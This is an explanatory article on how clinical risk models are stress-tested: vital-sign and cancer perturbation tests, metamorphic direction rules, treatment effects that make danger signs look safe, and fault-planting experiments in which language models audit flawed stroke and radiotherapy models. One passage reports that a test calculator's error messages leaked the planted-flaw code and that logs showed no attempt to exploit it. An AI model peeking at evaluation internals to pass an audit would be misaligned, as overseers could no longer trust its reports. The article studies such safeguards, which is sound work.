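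Neural networks can learn U-shaped curves, but they need examples at both ends. To see where the LSTM lost the response, Pias and colleagues recorded the outputs of its 16 internal units while changing one vital sign. They rescaled each output with a sigmoid function and compared its average in the dangerous range with its average in the normal range. The difference was mostly between 0.01 and 0.04, but it reached 0.14 to 0.16 in a few cases, including low temperature and rapid breathing, the same conditions that raised the LSTM's risk scores.

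The scale makes these differences look smaller than they are. A standard LSTM unit outputs values between −1 and 1, which the sigmoid function compresses to between 0.27 and 0.73. The largest possible difference is therefore about 0.46, and 0.15 is about a third of that. A difference of 0.01 to 0.04 is still a very weak reaction. The measurements show that the information is lost before the final layer, so adjusting only that layer or the threshold would not recover much. They do not show why training produced such units.

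### Resampling and reweighting

Deaths are rare in the training data, so Pias and colleagues tried three standard ways to give them more influence when training the LSTM. SMOTE adds artificial deaths by interpolating between real ones, and AdaSyn does the same but concentrates on patients who are hard to classify. Reweighting instead multiplies the penalty for errors on patients who died. With 13.2% deaths, balanced weights make each death count about 6.6 times as much as each survival.

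None of these methods helped much. With SMOTE, the LSTM still predicted low risk for patients with very high breathing rates, temperatures or systolic pressures. AdaSyn improved the response to high systolic pressure but did poorly elsewhere. Reweighting slightly improved the response to low systolic pressure in the eICU model but made it worse in the MIMIC-III model.

The reason is that these methods address the shortage of deaths, but the models lack examples of extreme values. If SMOTE combines two patients who breathed 22 and 30 times a minute, the new patient's rate lies between 22 and 30, so SMOTE can't produce a value more extreme than those already in the data. Pias and colleagues conclude that changing the training data is not a promising solution and that developers should build in medical knowledge, such as rules that catch obvious emergencies first. However, they did not try adding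 artificial patients with extreme vital signs to the training data, so their experiments support a narrower conclusion.

### Cancer models

Pias and colleagues generated another 205,414 test cases for breast cancer and more than 31,000 for lung cancer. Each case represents a patient with a worse tumour than the one in the seed record, not a patient whose condition changes over time, because a record in the SEER cancer registry describes a tumour at diagnosis. The main model was a small neural network that predicts five-year survival. For breast cancer, it gave an alert when the predicted chance of survival was below 0.71.

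| Change to the breast cancer record | Cases with an alert |
|---|---|
| Larger tumour | 0% |
| Cancer in 1 to 9 lymph nodes | 0% |
| Cancer in 10 or more lymph nodes | 74.4% |
| Larger tumour and more affected lymph nodes | 93% |
| Severe tumour size, lymph nodes and grade, seed patient survived | 90% |
| Severe tumour size, lymph nodes and grade, seed patient died | 98.9% |

As in the intensive-care tests, the network did much better when several inputs were abnormal. Its accuracy across all the breast cancer tests was 48.9%, compared with about 90% on patients in the ordinary test data who died.

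These averages also depend on how the cases were distributed. Pias and colleagues report alerts for 66.4% of the cases with affected lymph nodes, but they created about 90 cases for each number of nodes up to 84, so 89% of those cases had ten or more. The network missed every case in the two less severe stages, so weighting the three stages equally would lower the average to 25%. The tumour-size cases are even more lopsided, with tumours up to 986 mm across and about nine in ten larger than 100 mm.

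Changing the tumour's grade, a measure of how abnormal the cancer cells look and how fast they are likely to grow, made little difference. With seed patients who had survived, the network gave alerts for 4.6% to 7.4% of cases with grades 2 to 4. With seed patients who had died, it gave alerts for 57.9% to 65.8%, so the rest of the record mattered far more than the grade. Pias and colleagues attribute the slightly lower alert rate for grade 4 (63.9%) than for grade 3 (65.8%) to the small number of grade 4 patients in SEER, 3,002 compared with 81,749. But the actual death rates in those two groups were 21.3% and 19.1%, so a model trained on these data would probably not treat them very differently.

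The lung cancer network gave alerts in 80.1% of the tumour-size cases and 92.9% of the lymph-node cases. These rates are much higher than the breast cancer network's, but 84% of the lung cancer patients in the data died within five years, compared with 12.7% of the breast cancer patients. A model trained on data with so many deaths predicts death far more readily, whether or not it responds well to the tumour. Among the tree-based models, only AdaBoost responded to worsening cancer, and only to affected lymph nodes in lung cancer.

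### Later work on responsiveness

No independent group appears to have repeated these tests. Pias and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with access to the databases can regenerate the cases. Researchers have since mostly developed the method further or applied it to other kinds of model.

Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, give responsiveness a narrower, formal definition. It is the probability that a model's output reaches a target when the inputs undergo a feasible change:

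ρ(x) = P(f(x′) is in the target set)

Here x is the original record, x′ is a randomly chosen feasible change to it, and f is the model. The tester must state which changes are feasible and what else changes as a result. For a hospital model, the target could be any risk above the alert threshold. The rules could require that systolic pressure stay above diastolic and that the software recalculate mean arterial pressure. This would exclude the impossible patients described above.

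The definition also gives a minimum sample size. To show with an error probability of α that responsiveness is below τ, a tester needs more than ln α ÷ ln(1 − τ) random cases, even if none sets off an alert. With α = 0.05, that is 29 cases for τ = 10% and 299 for τ = 1%. From twelve cases without an alert, a tester could conclude only that responsiveness is below about 22%. The result applies to one patient's record at a time, so a hospital would have to repeat the test for many patients. The main demonstrations concern reoffending, content moderation and tests of language models, not medicine.

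A simpler approach checks only the direction in which a prediction changes, so it needs no threshold or risk estimate. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) proposes rules such as "a higher resting blood pressure should not lower the predicted risk of heart disease". The pilot study used data from 303 heart patients, with 61 test cases. The method is meant for intensive-care models, where such rules are harder to write because both high and low blood pressure can be dangerous.

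Pias and colleagues suggested that language models might recognize dangerous vital signs better than models trained only on patient data. Zeng and Zhang (2026) provide some evidence in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the probability that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They added respiratory readings that were better or worse than before at 4,545 points in the records of real MIMIC-IV patients. They also gave the model its own previous estimate, which they kept the same.

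| Strength of the change | Average effect of worsening | Average effect of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 percentage points | −11.7 percentage points |
| Moderate | +30.9 percentage points | −18.7 percentage points |
| Strong | +45.2 percentage points | −25.6 percentage points |

The model's estimate rose in 97% to nearly 100% of the worsening cases, depending on how strong the change was, and fell in 87% to 92% of the improving ones. Neutral information had no effect, and repeated information changed the estimate by only 0.7 points on average, so the model was responding to the medical content and not just to a longer prompt.

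The model's AUROC on the patients' unaltered records, however, was about 0.54, hardly better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.28, worse than predicting the overall outcome rate for every patient, which never scores above 0.25. A model can therefore react correctly to nearly every artificial deterioration and still barely distinguish real patients who have the outcome from those who don't. Zeng and Zhang had not trained or adapted the model for this task, and a stronger model might do better at both.

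Zeng and Zhang's experiment also included patients who improved, unlike the vital-sign tests by Pias and colleagues. Without such patients, a model that gave everyone a risk of 90% would get a perfect result because it would flag every critical patient. Qwen3-8B's risk estimates changed less when patients improved than when they worsened. This is partly because a risk of 20% can rise by 80 percentage points but fall by only 20. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the estimates still changed more for worsening patients when the changes in condition were moderate or strong. In a hospital, such a model might keep issuing warnings about patients who are already recovering.

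The earlier estimate in the prompt also had a large effect on the new one. When Zeng and Zhang raised the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% and left the patient's data unchanged, the new estimate rose by 26 points, about as much as it fell after a strong improvement in the patient's breathing. If the earlier estimate and the vital signs change together, a tester cannot tell which of them changed the new estimate.

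## Deciding what the model should have answered

If a tester changes the breathing rate in a surviving patient's record from 16 to 5 breaths per minute, the altered record has no known outcome because it describes a patient who never existed. The tester therefore has to supply the expected answer, and a model can fail the test because that answer is wrong. Software engineers call the difficulty of determining the correct answer the oracle problem. Testers of clinical models have mostly based the expected answer on doctors' risk estimates, published normal ranges, or rules about whether a prediction should rise or fall.

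### Doctors' estimates and normal ranges

Pias and colleagues used both doctors and normal ranges to label the 177,507 hospital cases. Two doctors reviewed 18 of them, the 12 worsening cases and six with several abnormal vital signs, and estimated each patient's risk of death as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers inferred the other 177,489 labels from the ranges that medical literature gives for healthy people. If a patient's vital signs stayed in a dangerous range, they labeled the case "death".

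A doctor can weigh a whole record and give a number to compare directly with the model's. But at two minutes a case, one doctor would need about 5,900 hours, or three working years, to get through the full set. Doctors also make mistakes, and *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites several studies in which physicians predicted individual patients' risks inaccurately. A tester could measure these errors by mixing in real records with known outcomes, and would need more than two doctors to see how much they disagree.

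Normal ranges are easy to apply, and anyone can reproduce the labels. However, a normal range only describes which readings are usual in healthy people, not how many patients with an abnormal reading die. The tester has to make two further assumptions, one to get from "abnormal" to "death" and another to get from there to "a risk of at least 22%".

### Rules about the direction of change

A metamorphic relation avoids the need for a correct risk. The tester scores a record before and after a change and checks only how the two predictions compare. For a change that should make the patient worse, the relation is:

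f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε

Here x is the original record, φ is the change, f is the predicted risk and ε is a small tolerance. If the original risk is 0.10 and ε is 0.01, any new prediction of at least 0.09 passes. For a change that should make no difference, such as a different entry for ethnicity, the tester uses an invariance relation:

|f(φ(x)) − f(x)| < ε

These rules detect a prediction that moves in the wrong direction, but not one that fails to move. A model that predicts 13% for every patient satisfies both rules, and so does a network that ignores oxygen saturation when the tester changes only that input. The tester can detect missing responses by also requiring a minimum rise, f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) + δ, but then has to justify the size of δ, which again requires some estimate of the true risk.

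*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) applied direction rules to eight language models. The study changed one vital sign at a time in 1,001 admission notes from MIMIC-IV and used clinical guidelines to sort the values into bands from very low to very high. A response was correct if the predicted risk of death rose when the value moved to a band further from normal and fell when it moved closer. On the full notes, the models averaged 67% correct.

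Averaging over patients hid many of these errors. Qwen 2.5 72B's predictions moved in the right direction for only 69.7% of individual changes, yet its average predictions passed every check that risk increases with severity. Evaluators should therefore count violations patient by patient. Many of the shifts in the full notes were tiny, so without a tolerance for small changes, some of the "wrong" directions may be mostly noise.

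The bands are open to question. They class a systolic pressure of 90 to 119 mmHg as normal and 120 to 139 as high, so a fall from 130 to 92 counts as an improvement. That may make sense for someone's long-term risk of heart disease, but it is a poor rule for an intensive-care patient who could be going into shock.

### A catalogue of rules for intensive care

In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen propose 12 relations for models trained on MIMIC data. Ten are direction rules, with a tolerance of 0.01, and two are invariance rules, with a tolerance of 0.05.

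| Predicted event | Change to the record | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Age 10 years higher | Risk does not fall |
| Death in hospital | SOFA, a score of organ failure, 2 points higher | Risk does not fall |
| Death in hospital | Lactate above 4 mmol/L | Risk does not fall |
| Death in hospital | Different type of intensive-care unit | No change |
| Decompensation | Oxygen saturation 5% lower | Risk does not fall |
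| Decompensation | Breathing rate above 25 a minute | Risk does not fall |
| Decompensation | Glasgow Coma Scale 3 points lower | Risk does not fall |
| Decompensation | Mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg | Risk does not fall |
| Onset of sepsis | Higher heart rate with lower systolic pressure | Risk does not fall |
| Onset of sepsis | Temperature above 38.3 °C or below 36 °C | Risk does not fall |
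| Onset of sepsis | Infection with organ dysfunction | Risk does not fall |
| Onset of sepsis | Different race or ethnicity entry | No change |

Decompensation is the MIMIC-III benchmark's hourly task of predicting death within 24 hours.

The rule about the type of unit is based only on "consensus", not on a guideline, and it looks doubtful because cardiac and trauma units admit different patients, so the type of unit may carry real information about risk. The rule about infection with organ dysfunction is very easy to pass because that combination is close to the definition of sepsis. The SOFA score is calculated from other measurements, so adding two points without changing those measurements produces an inconsistent record. Wu and colleagues plan to test the benchmark's LSTM models next, but the benchmark's 17 inputs do not include age, SOFA, lactate or the type of unit, so none of the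 four rules about death in hospital would apply to those models.

The paper sets out five steps for validating a relation before use:

1. Find an authoritative clinical source for it. The paper counts this as done for all 12.
2. Ask two or three intensive-care doctors to review it, and revise or drop it if fewer than 80% agree. This is only planned. With so few reviewers, one objection is enough to sink a rule.
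3. Check in real MIMIC-III patients that risk moves in the stated direction. This is also only planned.
4. Choose the size of the change by clinical convention, and exclude records in which the changed value is physiologically impossible. Wu and colleagues have applied this step.
5. Classify the relation as increasing, decreasing or invariant. They have applied this step too.

The catalogue is best read as a list of candidates, because the two missing steps are the ones most likely to expose a bad rule and the only experiment so far is a pilot on heart-disease data that tested five other relations. The third step also has a weakness, because real patients' outcomes depend on how doctors treated them.

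### When treatment makes a danger sign look safe

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), one system learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than the others.

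Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. Sending them home because a model predicted low risk would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not see what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 of these patients, it again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history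 of chest pain.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, put the reduction for asthma at 20% of the odds of death. About 10.9% of the pneumonia patients died, so for a patient at average risk, asthma would lower the prediction to 8.9%. The following equation shows how this can happen even if asthma is dangerous:

Observed risk = share treated × risk with treatment + share untreated × risk without treatment

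Suppose that 95% of patients with asthma go straight to intensive care, and that their risk of death is 8% with intensive care and 26% without it. The observed risk is then 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 26% = 8.9%. A prediction of 8.9% is correct for these patients under current care, but the relevant risk when deciding whether to send one of them home is 26%.

Lengerich and colleagues found similar patterns in intensive care. In three versions of MIMIC, the risk of death rises as blood sodium climbs above 145 mEq/L but starts to fall at 150, where staff give more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. In MIMIC-IV, the risk linked to creatinine, a marker of kidney dysfunction, peaks between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then drops as the use of continuous dialysis increases. A rule that higher creatinine must never lower the predicted risk would therefore mark an accurate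 model as faulty. Treatment is a plausible but unproven explanation for these patterns. The drop at high creatinine, for instance, could also reflect patients on long-term dialysis, who can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill.

This is a serious objection to tests that treat a dangerous sign as a future death, but it does not excuse every failure. The channel-wise LSTM's predicted risk rose from 0.01 to 0.58 when a patient's movement score on the coma scale improved by two points. The prediction is far more likely to be wrong than to reflect treatment, because treatment could explain the rise only if doctors saved nearly all the patients with the worse score and lost more than half of those with the better one.

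The objection also affects the catalogue's third validation step. In the pneumonia data, the rule that asthma does not lower risk would fail that step, although the doctors in the second step would probably accept it. Both results could be right, because the doctors would be judging how dangerous asthma is, while the data show what happened after treatment.

### Patients who could not exist

A patient whose oxygen saturation stayed at 75% for two days would normally breathe fast, have a racing heart and become confused. If a tester lowers only the saturation, the record shows none of these signs. A doctor might suspect a loose probe, so a low predicted risk would be defensible.

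Careless sampling makes this worse. In *DeVisE*, the lowest oxygen band runs from 1% to 91%, and the lowest band for systolic pressure starts at 1 mmHg. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues drew values evenly from the oxygen band, so more than half of those values should be below 50%. They acknowledge that the method produces rare values. The plausibility filter in the catalogue's fourth step would remove the most extreme ones, but it checks each value separately and would miss a systolic pressure below the diastolic.

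Their experiment also suggests how much the unchanged part of a record matters. When they replaced the full notes with short templates containing only the tested variables, the share of correct responses rose from 67% to 88%. They think the other information in a full note weakens the effect of the vital signs. Some of that weakening is appropriate, because the rest of the note still describes the original, healthier patient.

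Changing one input at a time is still a good way to find inputs that a model ignores. Real patients can also have odd combinations of readings. For example, a patient on beta blockers may be very ill without a racing heart. But a failure on a record with an odd combination is weaker evidence of danger than a failure on a coherent one. The catalogue's sepsis rule produces more coherent records because it raises heart rate and lowers blood pressure together. Pias and colleagues also tested cases with six abnormal vital signs at once, and the LSTM still missed more than half of them, while logistic regression missed 94%. Those failures are harder to blame on unrealistic patients, although the testers picked each value at random from its dangerous range.

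### Abnormal readings below the alert threshold

Even a realistic patient with a dangerous reading may have a risk of death below 22%. Suppose the seed patient's risk is 3%. To reach the threshold, the odds have to rise about ninefold:

(0.22 ÷ 0.78) ÷ (0.03 ÷ 0.97) = 9.1

Few single readings would raise a patient's risk from 3% to 22%. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, a fever above 41.5 °C adds a point or slightly more to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and would raise a risk of 3% to about 8%. This is only a rough guide, because the figure comes from treated patients in the late 1980s. Even patients who are plainly very ill do not easily reach the threshold for a warning. *Time spent in oxygen saturation 95–99% is associated with reduced mortality* covers 25,669 intensive-care patients on ventilators, of whom 17% died in hospital. A perfectly calibrated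 model would give this group an average risk of 0.17, which is too low for a warning.

The cancer tests show the same problem more clearly. Pias and colleagues expected an alert for every breast cancer of grade 2 or higher, and the model gives an alert when predicted survival is below 71%. But in their own data, about 81% of patients with grade 3 cancer and 79% of those with grade 4 survived for five years. A model that used only the grade and predicted these rates exactly would never give an alert, so it would fail every one of those cases.

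It is sensible for a hospital to want a warning about a patient who breathes five times a minute, whatever the exact risk of death, as a defender of the tests might point out. But that is a decision about when staff should come to the bedside, and it does not make the patient's risk 22%. The objection to the tests does not apply, however, to scores that fell as the patient got sicker, as those of logistic regression did when six vital signs rose.

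### Low oxygen saturation judged in three ways

A tester might start with the record of a surviving patient who had normal vital signs, an oxygen saturation of 96% and a predicted risk of death of 3%. The tester then lowers the saturation to 91% for all 48 hours and changes nothing else.

The doctors who worked with Pias and colleagues do not appear to have reviewed a case like this, since oxygen fell in only three of their cases, and temperature and diastolic pressure fell with it. New reviewers would probably ask whether the patient has chronic lung disease or is on a ventilator, because an oxygen reading of 91% can be deliberate. Martin, Gould and Shahid (2025), in *Conservative oxygen therapy in mechanically ventilated critically ill adult patients*, report a trial that aimed for 88% to 92% in one group of ventilated intensive-care patients. The trial had 16,500 patients, and the lower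 target did not meaningfully reduce deaths within 90 days, according to Currents' *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (2025). Suppose the reviewers' estimates for the altered patient run from 4% to 12%.

The tester can use normal ranges to decide the expected answer. *DeVisE* classes 91% as "very low", its most severe category. If the tester follows the labelling method of Pias and colleagues, the expected answer is "death" and the model should predict at least a 22% risk of death.

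The catalogue's direction rule for a five-point drop is for death within 24 hours, but a tester could apply it to death in hospital. With a tolerance of 0.01, the new prediction must be at least 2%.

The table applies these three standards to four possible models.

| Predicted risk, before and after | Doctors (4% to 12%) | Normal range (at least 22%) | Direction (at least 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, then 1% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
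| 3%, then 3% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 3%, then 8% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3%, then 25% | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The three sources agree only about the model whose prediction falls. For the last two models, the doctors and the normal range give opposite results. The failure rate can therefore vary greatly depending on which source is used, even when the predictions are identical.

Data from real patients partly support the direction rule for oxygen saturation. In the study of ventilated patients, more time at 94% or below was associated with higher mortality, and more time between 95% and 99% with lower mortality. But more time at 100% was also associated with higher mortality, perhaps again because staff give the most oxygen to the sickest patients. If the tester lowers a patient's saturation from 100% to 95%, the correct risk estimate may therefore fall, and the rule would penalize a model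 that had learned this. The rule therefore needs a stated starting range, such as 95% to 99%.

### A wrong prediction or the wrong use

A tester can check whether a prediction is right by looking at what happened to real patients with similar readings and similar care. Suppose a hospital finds 500 patients whose saturation stayed near 91% while their other vital signs were normal, and 40 of them (8%) died. A predicted risk of 3% would be too low, since it implies only 15 deaths. A model that predicts 8% is right, even though it fails the test based on normal ranges.

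Now suppose that staff gave extra oxygen to nearly all 500 patients, and that 25% would have died without it. The model's predicted 8% risk of death is still correct, because the model was trained on patients who received oxygen. But an alarm set to go off at a predicted risk of 22% would miss a patient who needs oxygen now. The mistake is using a model that predicts outcomes under normal care to decide who needs that care. More training data of the same kind would not help, because a better model would predict 8% even more reliably.

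Caruana (2022) makes the same distinction about the pneumonia model in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. The model suits a health insurer, which needs to know how patients fare under existing care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

Some test cases have no comparable patients in the records. Hardly anyone breathes five times a minute for 48 hours without staff stepping in, so the records cannot show what the risk would be. The expected answer rests on medical judgement alone, and a failed test shows that the model's output conflicts with doctors' judgement about an emergency. This is reason enough not to rely on the model as an alarm, but it doesn't measure the model's error in predicting deaths. Test designers can avoid much of this confusion by stating next to each expected answer whether it refers to death under usual care, death without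 treatment or the need for a bedside visit.

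## Checking that a test finds known faults

A model may pass a stress test because it is sound or because the test cannot detect what is wrong with it. Fault planting helps to distinguish these cases. The tester adds a known defect to a working model and runs the test on the altered version. For example, the tester could make a mortality model predict too low a risk whenever a patient breathes fewer than eight times a minute. If this model passes a stress test of vital signs, the test is not checking slow breathing properly.

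A fair experiment has four steps:

1. Make the flawed copies and keep some clean models for comparison.
2. Give all the models random names, so that whoever runs the test doesn't know which are flawed.
3. Write down in advance what counts as finding each flaw.
4. Count the flaws found, and also the false reports.

The clean models matter because a test that complains about everything will find every flaw. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in logs of AI agents working in electronic health records, then asked six language models to judge the logs. Judges that saw only an agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct logs. If an error left the final answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty log about as often as the correct one. Counting detections alone would have credited them with finding about half of these errors. Ghafouri therefore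 subtracts one rate from the other:

Discrimination = share of faulty cases flagged − share of clean cases flagged

For those judges the result was about zero.

### Flaws planted in stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models trained on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries in the 1990s. They used the earlier patients to train four kinds of model: logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each input. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. The eight models without planted flaws had AUROCs of about 0.79 in later patients.

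They made three flawed copies of each clean model by adding a function δ to its predicted log-odds f:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

| Planted flaw | δ(x) | Found by the language model | Found by a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low in a subgroup | −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | 24 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
| Reversed risk factor | −2 × (f(x) − f(x_ref)) | 21 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
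| Implausible step | +1 or −1 above a cut-off in age, systolic pressure or hours since the stroke | 24 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |

These errors are large. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a 21.5% risk of death (the average among the later patients) to 9.2%. In the second formula, x_ref is the same patient with one risk factor set to a reference value, such as no atrial fibrillation. Adding δ gives f(x_ref) − (f(x) − f(x_ref)), so a factor that used to add 0.6 to the log-odds now subtracts 0.6.

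GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send code to a calculator that returned the model's predictions for invented patients, but it could not see the model itself. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it asked for problems of the same three kinds that Liu and Yang had planted.

Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before training any model, and a program applied them. To get credit for finding a subgroup, GPT-6 Astra had to describe a group that largely overlapped with the planted one and report at least half the planted error. For a reversal, it had to name the risk factor. For a step, it had to give the right input and direction, and a cut-off that was off by no more than a tenth of the input's range. Before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed that the calculator's error messages exposed the code that added the flaw. They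 fixed this and logged every later call to the calculator, none of which was an attempt to look inside it.

GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so there are only 24 independent results, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest reversal, which affected a factor that had added just 0.29 to the log-odds.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. The comparison favored the script, because they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. Still, a script seems the better choice when the kind of flaw is known in advance. A general auditor would be most useful for flaws that nobody has thought of, but the experiment did not test this because the prompt named all three kinds.

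### What the failed reports described

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and the judging program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model. A reported step or subgroup passed if the average effect was at least 0.25 log-odds in the stated direction, and a reported reversal passed if the risk factor lowered the predicted risk on average. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, but 655 (60%) did.

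| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Too small | True only for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures described real effects. The 409 small steps all came from the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines, whose predictions are made of steps. But their median size was 0.15 log-odds, which would raise a risk of 21.5% to only 24.1%, and few clinicians would want each one reported. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size for a "too small" effect, so some of these reports describe negligible effects.

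The reports that a risk factor had the wrong direction are more troubling, because a reversed risk factor is a serious fault to report. Only 22 of the 113 checkable reports passed, and at least 21 of those described the planted reversals. Almost all the reports of other reversals were wrong about the model's average behaviour.

Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra for a formula that reproduced each model, and for any relationships a doctor would not expect. Its formulas were accurate, with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's, but they were longer, typically with 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. An accurate description of a model includes any noise the model has learned, so the relationships in it may not hold in patients. Of the 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra listed from the clean models, 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly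 chosen pairs of inputs.

### Why finding the flaws is not enough

GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. A hospital that rejected every model with a listed problem would reject 88% of clean models and at least 96% of flawed ones, a difference of 8 to 13 percentage points. If 5 of its 100 models had a flaw like the planted ones, the hospital would reject about 88 models, including 83 without such a flaw.

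GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so the order of the list helps somewhat. But it also listed problems for clean models, and in 11 of the 24 clean runs the checking program could not find the first problem listed in the model. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every report before a person reads it. This check doesn't require patient outcomes, and it would have cut the list from about 12 reports per run to between four and five.

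Some of the faults a test reports in clean models may be real, since "clean" only means that nobody planted a flaw. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, found that the first three networks they intended as healthy each made thousands of errors, and had to train others. They could count the errors because the task, screening radiotherapy requests, follows four written rules, whereas no such rules exist for a patient's risk of dying after a stroke.

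In Nusrat and Nusrat's main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the networks' internal weights. It found 16 of 18 planted flaws but cleared only two of five healthy networks without being forced to answer. The researchers consider the second result more important, because an auditor that can't recognize a sound model can't approve one for clinical use.

False alarms can be much rarer in simulations. In Liu and Yang's *Computation, not weight access* (2026), GPT-6 Astra with a calculator recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship. However, the paper counted a false alarm only if it concerned a place where other networks had a planted relationship. That standard is far easier to meet than reporting no problems at all.

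Evaluators can also set a statistical test's false-alarm rate in advance. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, tested a calibration audit on simulated data with and without planted errors. False alarms stayed near or below the 5% target in most settings, but the audit needed a stricter threshold when the data contained only a few groups of related observations, such as patients from the same hospital.

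### The heart-disease pilot

The heart-disease pilot in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* included a smaller experiment with a planted fault. Wu and colleagues trained three models on 80% of the 303 patients examined for coronary artery disease at the Cleveland Clinic, then applied five rules to the other 61. Under the first four rules, the predicted risk should not fall, and under the fifth it should not change, within the same tolerances as in the intensive-care catalogue.

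| Change to the record | Logistic regression (AUROC 0.871) | Random forest (AUROC 0.900) | Neural network (AUROC 0.849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5 years higher | 0.0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure 15 mmHg higher | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol 30 mg/dL higher | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression 1 unit higher | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Sex swapped | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |

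Each percentage is the share of patients for whom a model broke the rule. ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise that suggests poor blood supply to the heart.

The rule about sex is a bad one. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, reproduced a model from the original 1986 study of these patients. In that model, sex changes the odds of disease by a factor of about 2.3. A model that has learned this difference will break the rule for most patients, so the last row mainly measures how much each model uses sex.

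### The reversed blood-pressure fault

Wu and colleagues planted a fault by flipping the sign of every resting blood pressure in both the training and the test data, then retrained the models. They report that AUROC changed by at most 0.007, while the violation rate for the blood-pressure rule shifted by 31 to 67 percentage points.

That shift is just the original models' violation rate, because no cases were tested on the faulty models. The plausibility filter excludes any altered pressure outside 80 to 220 mmHg. A pressure of 130 became −130, and adding 15 gave −115, so the filter excluded all 61 patients and the faulty models' violation rate was recorded as zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the zero is not a pass, and argue that losing every test case is itself a warning. That is true, but a basic range check on the input data would give the same warning without any model or rule.

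Removing the filter would not have fixed the experiment. In a logistic regression, a given change to an input moves every patient's risk in the same direction, so the original model must have given blood pressure a negative weight. Retraining on negated values would make that weight positive, so adding 15 would raise every patient's risk and the faulty model would pass all 61 cases.

The fault was also nearly harmless. A logistic regression trained and used on negated pressures gives each real patient the same prediction as before, because the weight changes sign along with the input, so AUROC did not change. A more useful experiment would freeze the original model and negate the pressures only afterwards, as a software error in a hospital might. It would also raise the patient's true pressure before the faulty software processes it.

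### Were the disease labels reversed?

Wu and colleagues state that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease, but according to the dataset's documentation the rate should be 45.9%. *Heart Disease* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1988) defines 0 as no disease and 1 to 4 as disease, and *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988) lists 164 Cleveland patients with a 0 and 139 with a higher value. Pattabhi found that the counts for values 1 to 4 match the original study exactly, so the documentation is correct.

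The share without disease is 54.1%, close but not equal to the stated figure. Altered copies of the data match better. Pattabhi reports that a 303-patient copy on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, reverses the outcome. Such copies label 165 patients (54.5%) as 1. Mohiuddin, Hossain and Sayeed (2026), in *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks*, also report 165 positive patients out of 303 in a file they attribute to UCI, so Wu and colleagues are probably not alone in using such a copy.

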